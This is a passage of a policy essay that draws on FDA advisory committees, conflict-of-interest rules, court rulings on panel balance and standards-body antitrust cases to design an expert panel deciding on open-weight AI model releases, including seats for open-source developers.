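The FDA appoints the members, usually for up to four years, and adds temporary members who know the disease under discussion. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts 1,315 participants, half of them temporary, at 88 meetings. The agency therefore picks about half of a typical panel when it already knows which drug the panel will discuss. It could use these picks to get a convenient answer, but the evidence that it does is weak. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's later decision at 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' majority at 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

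Before the meeting, the sponsor (the company that wants to sell the drug) writes a briefing document. FDA staff normally write a separate one, and the agency posts both online. At the meeting, an official reads out a statement about conflicts of interest. The sponsor then presents its trials, FDA reviewers present their own analysis of the same data, and the committee members question both. Patients, doctors and campaigners then get a few minutes each to speak at a public hearing.

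The committee then discusses and votes on questions the FDA has written. Members vote simultaneously by pressing a button, so nobody can follow a respected colleague's vote, and then each explains their vote for the record.

The wording of the question put to a panel matters. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, for which the FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of a trial. Both panels voted to wait, but the votes were only advisory, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

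### Consumer, patient and industry representatives

Most members are doctors and scientists, but three others usually attend:

| Member | Whose view they bring | Vote on drug panels? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer representative | The general public | Yes |
| Patient representative | People with the disease, or their carers | Usually |
| Industry representative | Drug companies in general | No |

The law on drug panels requires the industry representative to come from a part of the industry that the decision does not directly affect. The representative can correct a technical mistake or explain how a factory works, but can't vote. The FDA does not expect the representative to be impartial, because the representative openly speaks for the industry.

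The FDA does expect consumer and patient representatives to be impartial, but their ties to industry have had less attention than the scientists'. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as having no such donors when they could not find a donor list. They did not test whether the ties affected votes.

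The head of a patients' charity may want a drug approved because patients are desperate for it, whoever funds the charity. This makes the influence of the funding hard to isolate, so a seat meant for the public can become a second seat for the drug's sponsor without anybody noticing.

### Conflict rules and waivers

Voting members count as temporary government employees. Federal law bars them from taking part in decisions that could affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, young child or employer, unless the agency grants a waiver. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA regularly granted waivers in 2006 when the financial interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or when the need for the member's expertise outweighed the conflict. Guidance from 2008 generally ruled out anyone with more than $50,000 at stake.

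The FDA publishes these waivers. It treats weaker ties, such as an active role in a charity that the sponsor funds, as a problem of appearance, and it can give a member separate permission to take part despite them. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the agency issues such permissions at 27% of meetings and has never posted any. The section of the disclosure form that covers these ties is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form, so a member could miss it by accident.

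### Whether financial ties change votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of participants disclosed one, but only 1% of members recused themselves. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh et al., 2021) found a similar share of meetings affected on the gastrointestinal drugs committee, where at least one member had a conflict at 71% of 34 voting meetings.

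Lurie's team then recounted the votes at the 76 meetings where members had voted on particular drugs, leaving out everyone with a conflict. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides. The margins also tended to shift this way when the team left out only members with ties to the sponsor's competitors. Open-weight developers would expect the opposite, since they fear that people with ties to a competitor will vote against them. Perhaps doctors who consult for drug companies are more favourable to drugs in general.

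Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), who now publishes as Kanter, separated these ties more carefully in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*. The study covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties:

- Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting its way.
- Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not statistically significant.
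- Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds.

If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, these ratios would mean a 60% chance for a member tied only to the sponsor and an 83% chance for a member who sat on the sponsor's advisory board. It is uncertain whether the ties cause the votes, because a company may invite people onto its board who already like its drug. But the panel has the same problem either way, because some of its voting members are inclined to favor the sponsor.

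The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. On a panel of 15, a conflict rate of 28% means about four members. If each is ten percentage points more likely to vote for the drug, together they add 0.4 of a vote on average, which will rarely change the majority. Four panelists who serve on the sponsor's advisory board would add about 1.3 votes, enough to decide some close cases. Lurie's recount also leaves out any influence conflicted members had on other members during the discussion.

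### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the panel's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare, or 88%. Earlier studies that they cite found disagreement in 22% of cases from 2008 to 2015, and in 28% of decisions on new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

The 88% agreement rate is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because most votes favour approval and so does the FDA. Of the 207 votes on new drugs in the comparison, 147 were positive, so an agency that ignored its panels and approved everything would have matched 71% of them. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may also have agreed with its advisers before consulting them, or chosen advisers who would agree.

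Negative votes are more informative, and the result depends on how long one waits:

| Vote on a new drug | One year later | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | The FDA had approved 85% | The FDA had approved 97% |
| Against approval | The FDA had not approved 88% | The FDA had not approved 67% |

Drugs approved after a negative vote typically won approval 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days for drugs with a positive vote. New trial results may have justified many of these reversals, but the FDA usually didn't reconvene the panel to review them. Panels voted a second time on eight drugs and backed all of them, including six they had previously rejected. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* attributes the failure to reconvene panels to a wish to avoid scrutiny. The voting data can't establish that motive, since meetings are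 also slow and expensive.

The FDA can avoid an unwelcome advisory committee vote simply by not holding one. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite a study that found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is the best-known case of the FDA overruling an advisory committee. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to work. With more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, and the other still showed no benefit. FDA staff and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the committee in November 2020, although an FDA statistician disagreed with its favourable reading of the trials. The committee voted on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence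 that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because of an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit, as long as the company runs another trial. The effect was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. At the meeting, FDA officials had told the panel that they were not using amyloid to predict benefit. Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, later a co-author of the Daval study.

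There was a case for the FDA's decision. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, and later trials of similar drugs found a modest slowing of decline. But the agency relied on the amyloid argument without asking the panel about it, though it could have. Medicare largely declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The panel had no veto, but sceptics could cite its public vote.

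### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve as advisory committee members where the law allowed the agency to exclude them. They could still attend as members of the public. Industry representatives on drug panels had no vote, so the change affected the panels' discussions more than their votes. That September, George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs.

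That has not fully happened. In the summer of 2026 a committee voted on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In September the FDA began a national search for members, with one notice for voting experts and another for consumer representatives (FDA, 2026).

In July, an FDA panel met to discuss peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel was set to include people who promote the products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses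 broader use of certain peptides*). A few appointments can decide a vote that close. Removing industry employees does little for a panel's neutrality if enthusiasts with other ties replace them.

The people in charge of appointments have also kept changing. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time on 1 December, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

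### Using conflict rules to replace a panel

Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules to remove advisers they dislike. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone with an EPA research grant from its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that scientists could not advise the agency independently while it paid for their research, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

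The worry about grants was reasonable, since advisers may hesitate to criticise an agency that funds them. But Pruitt's rule exempted state, local and tribal governments that received grants, and it put no matching limit on advisers who took money from the industries the EPA regulates. Critics objected that the rule would push out university scientists and leave industry consultants in place. They also noted that the EPA had not previously treated a grant as a conflict of interest in itself.

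Courts sided with the critics, mostly on narrow grounds. In early 2020 a federal judge in New York and an appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not properly explained why it changed its policy. The judge struck down the ban on grant recipients, and the agency did not appeal. In 2021, under President Biden, a new EPA head dismissed every member of two of the main committees and rebuilt them, so administrations of both parties have been tempted to reshape these panels.

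The vaccine case went further. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines for Americans, and insurers must cover those it recommends. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department added that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028, a reason that concerns control of the committee rather than conflicts of interest. Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Even if all of those conflicts were serious, they would not explain why he dismissed the other members.

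Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, critics noted that one appointee had claimed without evidence that COVID-19 vaccines cause miscarriages. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the plaintiffs would probably win (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The judge wrote that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, so the committee probably broke a law requiring federal advisory panels to be "fairly balanced". Appointments had historically taken about two years and included conflict and ethics forms. The secretary, who had objected to conflicts of interest, skipped much of that process, and the new appointments took less than four months even by the most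 generous estimate.

The order suspended 13 appointments and the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the advice to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. It did not reinstate the dismissed members. When an appeals court heard the government's case in October, the committee had no quorum and had not met since the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government contested only the suspension of the appointments, not of the votes. One appeals judge complained that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointments. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

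The lawsuit stopped a panel that was probably unlawful, but it left the country without a working one. The same outcome for an AI panel would leave developers waiting for release decisions. Unless the law said what happens when a panel cannot meet, a government could dismiss the members to block every open-weight release, or to let every release through.

### Designing a panel for open-weight releases

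An AI release panel should copy the FDA's practice of separate briefings, with the developer and the assessor each explaining what the tests showed, so that members can see where the two disagree. A joint document like the one for aducanumab might save time, but it would hide the disagreements members most need to hear about. The panel could also easily have members vote simultaneously and record their reasons.

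Other parts of the FDA's procedure give the agency too much freedom. A government that can choose when to call a panel, who joins it and what to ask can get most of the results it wants without breaking a rule. For AI, the law could require a meeting whenever a model's estimated risk falls within a set distance of the release threshold. It could also fix the main question in advance. The agency could draw temporary members by lot from a list of qualified people, though for some topics the list would be very short.

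The agency should also have to give written reasons when it departs from a vote, and return to the panel before it relies on a new argument. With aducanumab, the FDA was more lenient than its panel, but the same rule would protect an open-weight developer from an agency that was stricter. If a panel found that a model adds little biological risk, and officials then wanted to refuse its release because of the risk of cyberattacks, the developer would at least be entitled to a panel vote on that risk.

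Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a panel should worry most about people who advise only one company. Experts with several clients can still be biased if those clients want the same outcome. A doctor who consults for a sponsor and its competitors has conflicting interests, but an AI researcher who consults for three closed-model companies may have three incentives to oppose an open-weight release. The conflict rules should therefore consider which outcomes a person's ties favor, as well as how many ties there are.

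The EPA and vaccine cases suggest some protections against a purge. A conflict-of-interest rule should treat similar ties alike, whoever pays. A rule that barred anyone who had taken a grant from a charity concerned about AI risk but allowed consultants to AI companies, or the reverse, would sound like an ethics reform but would largely decide how the panel voted. New rules should apply only to new appointments, unless a sitting member's conflict is serious. Officials should have to remove members one at a time and give a reason for each removal.

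A detailed charter also helps. Murphy could check the new vaccine advisers against a charter that called for expertise in vaccines. A charter for an AI panel could similarly require some members who have modified open models and others who understand the relevant biology or computer security. This protection is limited because officials can often rewrite the rules. Murphy notes that in December 2025, while the case was under way, the government dropped its general requirement for a plan to balance each committee's membership.

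### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can order it off the market, and pharmacies will stop selling it. The agency accepts weaker evidence for accelerated approval because it can reverse the decision later. An AI panel has no equivalent, because nobody can recall published model weights. The nearest substitute is staged release, which could reveal some problems, but the people with early access would probably not include the attackers the panel worries about.

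Drug panels also have much better evidence than AI panels. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar patients. The calculation works because each patient is an independent test of the drug. An AI panel may be asked to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, from a model that a developer can publish only once. It can learn from laboratory tests whether the model helps novices with one step of making a weapon, but it must guess how many people would try to make one and how many would fail at some other step.

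Delay also affects AI models differently from drugs. A drug delayed 700 days after a negative vote may still be valuable, because the disease has not changed and the patent may have years to run. An open-weight model delayed that long would be obsolete. When a panel tells a drug company "not yet," it is asking for another trial, but the same answer to an AI developer is close to a refusal. An AI panel should therefore say what evidence would change its mind and hold the second vote within weeks.

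Secrecy is a further difficulty. Only two of the 409 FDA meetings were closed in a way that hid their subject from the public. An AI panel might have to discuss which steps of pathogen production a model can explain, and it could not do so in public. It could publish the votes, the members' ties and as much of the reasoning as is safe, but a suspicious developer would still have to trust the panel more than a drug company has to trust the FDA.

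A vote is also harder to interpret when evidence is thin. If ten of eleven experts reject a drug after reading the same trials, they have probably noticed a real weakness in the data. But the members of an AI panel that splits eight to seven over a rare catastrophe may agree about every test result and differ only in their prior beliefs. Asking each member for a probability and a range, and publishing all the estimates, would be more useful. If the estimates ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000, an official could not honestly present the majority's verdict as a scientific finding, and would have to defend the decision as a choice about how much risk to accept.

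## Seats for open-source developers

A panel could follow all of these rules and still include nobody who has published a model's weights. Open-weight developers would have reason to distrust such a panel, and the obvious remedy is to reserve a seat for them. Bills usually call this an "open-source" seat, although many of these developers publish little more than their weights. The seat's potential benefits depend on why the panel needs it.

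### Three reasons for a seat

One reason to give open-source developers a seat is expertise. A panel of virologists and security specialists may not know how quickly people strip the safeguards from a new model, or which free models can already do the same things. An academic who studies fine-tuning could also tell them this, even if that academic had never released a model. That person should follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other experts and does not need a vote, since answering questions and correcting drafts would be enough.

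A seat can also give a voice to people affected by the decision. A refusal hurts the developer and the startups, researchers and hospitals that planned to run the model on their own computers. They should be able to choose and replace their representative, even if that person knows little biology. The representative needs to see the evidence, raise objections and publish a dissent. A vote would help, but the FDA's industry representatives speak for drug companies without one.

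Open-weight developers may also want a check on their rivals. If closed-model companies have votes or help write the tests, someone has to notice when a technical rule happens to exclude open models. Someone who sells services based on open weights would do this well, but an impartial academic probably would not. Whoever holds this seat needs a vote, or at least the power to send a disputed ruling to the full panel. The argument for this seat is much weaker if closed-model companies have no seats and no part in writing the tests.

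One person can't easily serve as an advocate for open-source developers, their accountable representative and an impartial expert. Advocating for a group makes it hard to be impartial, and someone who must answer to hundreds of small developers isn't free to judge on the evidence alone.

### How courts treat the duty of fair balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers panels of outsiders that advise the US government. Each panel's members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and suited to the panel's work. The Act does not cover groups made up only of federal employees, so it would not apply to a review that officials carry out themselves, as under the White House framework.

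Congress did not define fair balance, and judges have disagreed for decades about whether they can enforce it. In the best-known case, the advocacy group Public Citizen sued over the makeup of a food safety committee. Six of the committee's 18 members worked for food companies and six for federal agencies, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*. Public Citizen lost in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), but the three appeals judges disagreed. One found that the group had not proved its claim, another thought courts could not decide such a question, and the third partly dissented. Three years later a federal trial court called the case law a "legal quagmire" in *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), which concerned an FDA panel.

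The case closest to a request for an open-source seat also failed. Public-health groups wanted one member on each of six industry committees that advise US trade negotiators, because none had anyone from public health. Judge Smith (2008), writing for a federal appeals court in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, found that neither the Act nor the trade law gave judges a standard to apply. He could not tell whether adding a public-health member would create the right balance. The ruling was narrow, and Smith accepted that more detailed regulations might make balance reviewable in other cases.

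Regulated companies have used the same law. In the 1990s, a coalition of mining companies worried that a badly designed federal study of diesel fumes would justify needlessly strict rules. According to the Fifth Circuit, the coalition sued over the panel reviewing the study, and a trial court stopped the panel's meetings until the agency complied with the Act. Open-weight developers who distrust a capability test could make a similar complaint about the people who approved it.

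Challenges are more likely to succeed when a panel is plainly lopsided. In 2020 a judge halted the work of a Justice Department commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The challenge to the new vaccine committee also succeeded, at least at first. But two scientists who had advised the Environmental Protection Agency lost *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), in which they argued that the Biden administration had unlawfully purged its committees to get the climate policies it wanted.

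Even a successful lawsuit may not produce a balanced panel. Raymond reports that the government's lawyer in the vaccine case argued that the committee cannot meet because a court might block any new members too. Open-weight developers would therefore be unwise to rely on a general duty of balance. They should want the law to reserve a seat for them and define who qualifies, because a judge can easily check whether that seat is filled.

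### The one-third rule for safety standards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private body that accredits the organisations that write US technical standards. Under its balance rules, no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on a committee that writes other standards. ANSI (2025) tells committees to consider at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest. Committees normally classify members by the business of their employer or of whoever sponsors their participation, so if a closed-model company paid for an academic to attend, the academic would usually count in that company's category.

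The cap is flexible. ANSI calls it the historical criterion and lets its council approve alternatives. If a committee lacks balance and has no approved alternative, it must try to recruit the missing members, but it can keep working. Nobody has to investigate whether one interest dominates unless an affected party complains in writing.

A cap also does not guarantee anyone a seat. On a nine-member AI panel where producers can hold three seats, closed-model companies could take all three. If open and closed developers counted as separate categories, each could hold three seats, giving AI companies six of the nine. ANSI forbids committees from inventing categories to get around the balance rule, but this split would be easy to defend because the two groups have different interests. It would be safer to cap AI developers at three seats in total and reserve at least one of those for a developer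 that mainly publishes open weights.

### What one seat, three seats and a two-thirds rule allow

For the nine members to refuse a release, five must vote for refusal under a simple majority rule, or six under a two-thirds rule. The table shows how many allies the open-source members would need, assuming that all nine vote and the open-source members vote together.

| Open-source members | To stop a refusal that needs 5 votes | To stop a refusal that needs 6 votes | To win an approval that needs 6 votes |
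|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 allies | 3 allies | 5 allies |
| Three | 2 allies | 1 ally | 3 allies |

A single member decides a simple majority vote only when the other eight split evenly. If each of the eight were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 27% of the time, and three members voting together would decide 78% of cases. If each of the others had a 70% chance of voting to refuse, the figures would fall to 14% and 57%. These are probably overestimates, because panellists who have read the same evidence tend to agree more often than they would if their votes were independent.

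A lone open-source member can still read the confidential evidence, ask why a test assumed such a skilled attacker, and publish a dissent that other developers can check. But the other eight members can ignore all of this, and officials can then claim that they consulted the open-source community. In the Swedish experiments on decision-making, students who had been heard were no more willing to accept the result than those who had not, so consultation may not make developers more willing to accept the body's decisions either.

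A two-thirds rule protects open-weight developers only if it applies to refusals. If a nine-member panel votes 5–4 to approve a release, the developer can publish when refusal requires six votes, but not when approval does. A two-thirds rule for changing the release threshold would be more even-handed, since it would make the threshold harder to tighten or relax. Three open-source members with one ally could then stop officials from moving the threshold after a disappointing result, but they could also block a change justified by new evidence.

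The one-third cap fits well with a two-thirds rule because a group with three of the nine votes can't block the other six, though it can if one of the six is missing. ANSI gives the example of defining consensus as approval by at least two thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions. If one member steps aside because of a conflict of interest and the other five vote to refuse, they have only 62.5% of the eight votes, so the three open-source members can block the refusal. Recusals would be common on an AI panel, so it should have substitutes ready. Otherwise, recusals would regularly give a veto to any group of three that voted as a bloc.

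### Two companies that used safety standards against a rival

The fear that rivals will misuse a safety body is not far-fetched. The US Supreme Court has decided two cases in which they did.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most US states have adopted. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the question to the chairman, who prepared the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead,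 implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law but was out of business by the time the Supreme Court ruled. The Court found for the company by 6–3 in May 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp*. It held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

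*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Most were steel, and Indian Head made a plastic version. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt. One of its expert panels supported a proposal to add plastic pipe to the code, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, and its partners recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The recruits included sales staff, employees from unrelated divisions and an executive's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. No one had broken the association's rules, but the Supreme Court decided by 7–2 that antitrust law still applied.

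Something like the ASME letter could easily happen in AI. Suppose an employee of a closed-model company chairs a private assessor's working group on tampering. The company asks whether a model meets the standard if users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The chair answers no in a one-page letter, and the company's salespeople show it to a bank that was about to adopt an open model. The full panel never votes on the letter, so having an open-source member on the panel would not have helped. The assessor should therefore publish every interpretation of its rules, bar anyone with a stake in an interpretation from drafting it, and let any member demand a vote of the full panel.

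The pipe case shows that votes by large memberships can be packed. Closed-model companies could enrol their staff before a vote on the release threshold, and supporters of a popular open model could enrol its users. Expert panels are harder to pack because they are small and somebody has to approve each member.

Antitrust law would give open-weight developers less protection if the assessor were a government panel rather than a private body. In the pipe case, the Court stressed that the association was private, even though governments routinely adopted its code. US law generally protects genuine lobbying of government, even when it aims to hurt a competitor. A company that persuaded a federal panel to tighten its threshold would therefore be much harder to sue than one that manipulated a private assessor. This makes a seat with real power more important on a government panel.

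### California's Board of Frontier Models

The nearest an open-source seat has come to becoming law is a California bill of 2024, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a state agency would have written the auditing rules and updated the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. Neither could take effect without the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models:

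- The governor would appoint five members, with the state Senate's approval: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics who specialise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two more members, with no stated qualifications.

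The board could have blocked a rule it thought unfair, but it would not have judged individual models. The open-source member would have needed allies to block a rule. The governor's five appointees could have outvoted the rest, and whoever appointed a member could have dismissed that member at any time.

The bill also barred members from taking instructions from anyone or having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. A Meta employee who held shares in the company, then the leading American publisher of open weights, would have been ineligible if Meta trained a model large enough to fall under the law. The seat could have gone to an academic, a volunteer or the founder of a small company. That member would have brought expertise, and perhaps sympathy for open-weight developers, but could not have acted as their delegate or as a commercial check on their rivals.

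The bill's cost threshold protected small developers better. The bill covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million, and according to an analysis for the California Assembly, only the legislature could change that figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. Even if the board had approved a different computing threshold every year, the law would not have covered a team that spent $50 million training an open model from scratch.

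There is little sign that the seat softened opposition. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several open-source groups continued to oppose or criticise the bill. They worried mainly about developers' responsibility for what others did with modified copies of their models, which a vote on the board would not have changed. The California Assembly analysis addressed this concern by stating that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's own control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting chiefly that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

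California passed a different AI safety law a year later, and the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists no such board. The industry resisted that law less, but the law also required less of developers. The comparison suggests that companies care more about what a law requires than about who sits on its board, though it cannot show that representation is worthless.

### The Homeland Security board and Eclipse PanEval

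In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on protecting power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. The 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, public officials and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Critics noticed that Meta was missing. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies.

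That explanation was neutral between open and closed models, but the rule still kept the country's most important open-weight developer off the board. IBM's chief executive was a member, and IBM publishes open models, but its business was very different from that of a small laboratory. Federal law lets the secretary exempt such boards from the duty of fair balance. The new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025, so there was less than a year to see whether the missing seat mattered.

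An open-source community can also run its own evaluations instead of seeking a seat on another organisation's panel. The Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched PanEval in 2026 as a free set of tools for testing general-purpose models. In *Eclipse PanEval*, the foundation promises that no single organisation will control the project and that companies, academics and independent developers can contribute on equal terms. The tests cover accuracy, safety, bias and robustness, and are meant to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

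Anyone who distrusts such a test can read the code and run it again, which protects against hidden bias better than one vote in nine. But contributors who take part on equal terms may still have unequal influence. The foundation calls participation "meritocratic", so a company that pays ten engineers to work on the project will probably shape it more than a volunteer who contributes in their spare time. PanEval also leaves the choice of a release threshold to others.

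PanEval could raise another kind of suspicion because it builds on FlagEval, a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The United States put the academy on a trade blacklist in 2025. The Eclipse Foundation says it keeps a separate codebase partly to reduce this risk. American officials might trust PanEval less than a test written by OpenAI, even though open-weight developers might trust it more.

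### Who could speak for open source

Open-weight developers have no common employer, customer or government. Özcan and colleagues describe several motives for publishing weights. Some developers believe in open science or think that public scrutiny finds more faults than internal testing. Others want to make a rival's product cheap, or to increase demand for something else they sell. France's Mistral also presents its open models as a way for the country to gain control over its own AI. These groups would want different things from a representative:

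| Group | What it might want from the panel | Where it could part ways with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Freedom to publish some models while selling others | They can afford expensive tests that would stop smaller laboratories |
| Small companies that sell open models | Quick, cheap decisions | They may welcome limits on Chinese competitors |
| Chinese laboratories | Access to foreign users | A US government is unlikely to give them a seat |
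| Non-profits and academics | Models they can inspect and modify | They may accept long delays, because an older model is still useful for research |
| Hobbyists | Free models that run on their own computers | Few of them train models anywhere near the threshold |

It would be hard to define who qualifies for the seat. Meta, for example, built its reputation in AI on open weights, then introduced closed models as well. Such a company gains when its own open models pass assessment and when other companies' open models fail. A rule could require the member's employer to earn most of its AI revenue from open models, but non-profits have little revenue, and many companies earn their money from cloud services that run both open and closed models.

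Chinese laboratories are a harder problem. They publish many of the best open models, so leaving them out would exclude much of the open-source community. American startups and researchers who build on Chinese weights could represent some of that community's interests, since they want the models to remain available but have no obvious reason to help the Chinese companies sell anything else.

### Appointment, election and selection by lot

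A government that appoints the open-source member can check the person's knowledge and conflicts of interest. It can also pick someone who agrees with it, and if it can dismiss the member at will, as California's governor could have, the member has a reason to keep agreeing. Appointment works best for a seat meant to provide expertise, especially if the official must choose from a shortlist drawn up by outsiders.

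Election suits a seat for people affected by the decision, but it is unclear who should be allowed to vote. If every account on a model-sharing site had a vote, a company could create thousands of accounts. Votes in proportion to downloads would favour the largest developers, and one vote per organisation would encourage people to set up organisations to gain votes. Steel-pipe makers once won a vote of nearly 800 people by recruiting only 230 voters. Limiting the vote to developers who had published a model at least a year earlier would make this kind of recruitment harder, but it would exclude people who use models without publishing them.

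A lottery is harder to manipulate, because no official or company can choose the winner. But one draw can produce an unrepresentative member. Suppose 40 people qualify and half work for large companies. A single seat would go to someone from a large company half the time, and three seats would all go to people from large companies about 12% of the time. The panel could avoid this by drawing one member from companies, one from non-profits and universities, and one from independent developers. Whoever writes the list of qualified people would still have some influence, so the criteria should be public and simple.

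For a seat meant as a check on rivals, a mixture of selection methods seems best. Open-weight organisations would nominate candidates, a lottery would choose among them, and officials could reject the winner only for a stated reason, such as an undisclosed tie. The member should serve a fixed term so that officials cannot dismiss a critic.

### Whether the seat is itself a conflict of interest

A person who sells open-weight models has money at stake in any rule about releasing them. An assessment body that excludes experts with shares in closed-model companies would therefore look inconsistent if it gave an open-weight developer a vote.

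Excluding everyone with an interest can also unbalance a panel, as critics said of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on advisers who held its grants. An appeals court let a nonprofit challenge the ban on that ground, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020). In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), another appeals court held that federal regulations gave judges enough of a standard to review the ban. According to LexBlog's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* (2020), the ruling that struck down the ban did not require the agency to reconsider any existing committee's membership. None of these rulings settled how to weigh balance against conflicts of interest.

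US ethics rules deal with the problem partly by classing some advisers, such as those who speak for industry at the FDA, as representatives of a group and exempting them from most of the conflict-of-interest law that binds experts. This is more honest than calling an advocate an expert, but the experiments with jars of coins suggest that disclosing an interest does not make it harmless.

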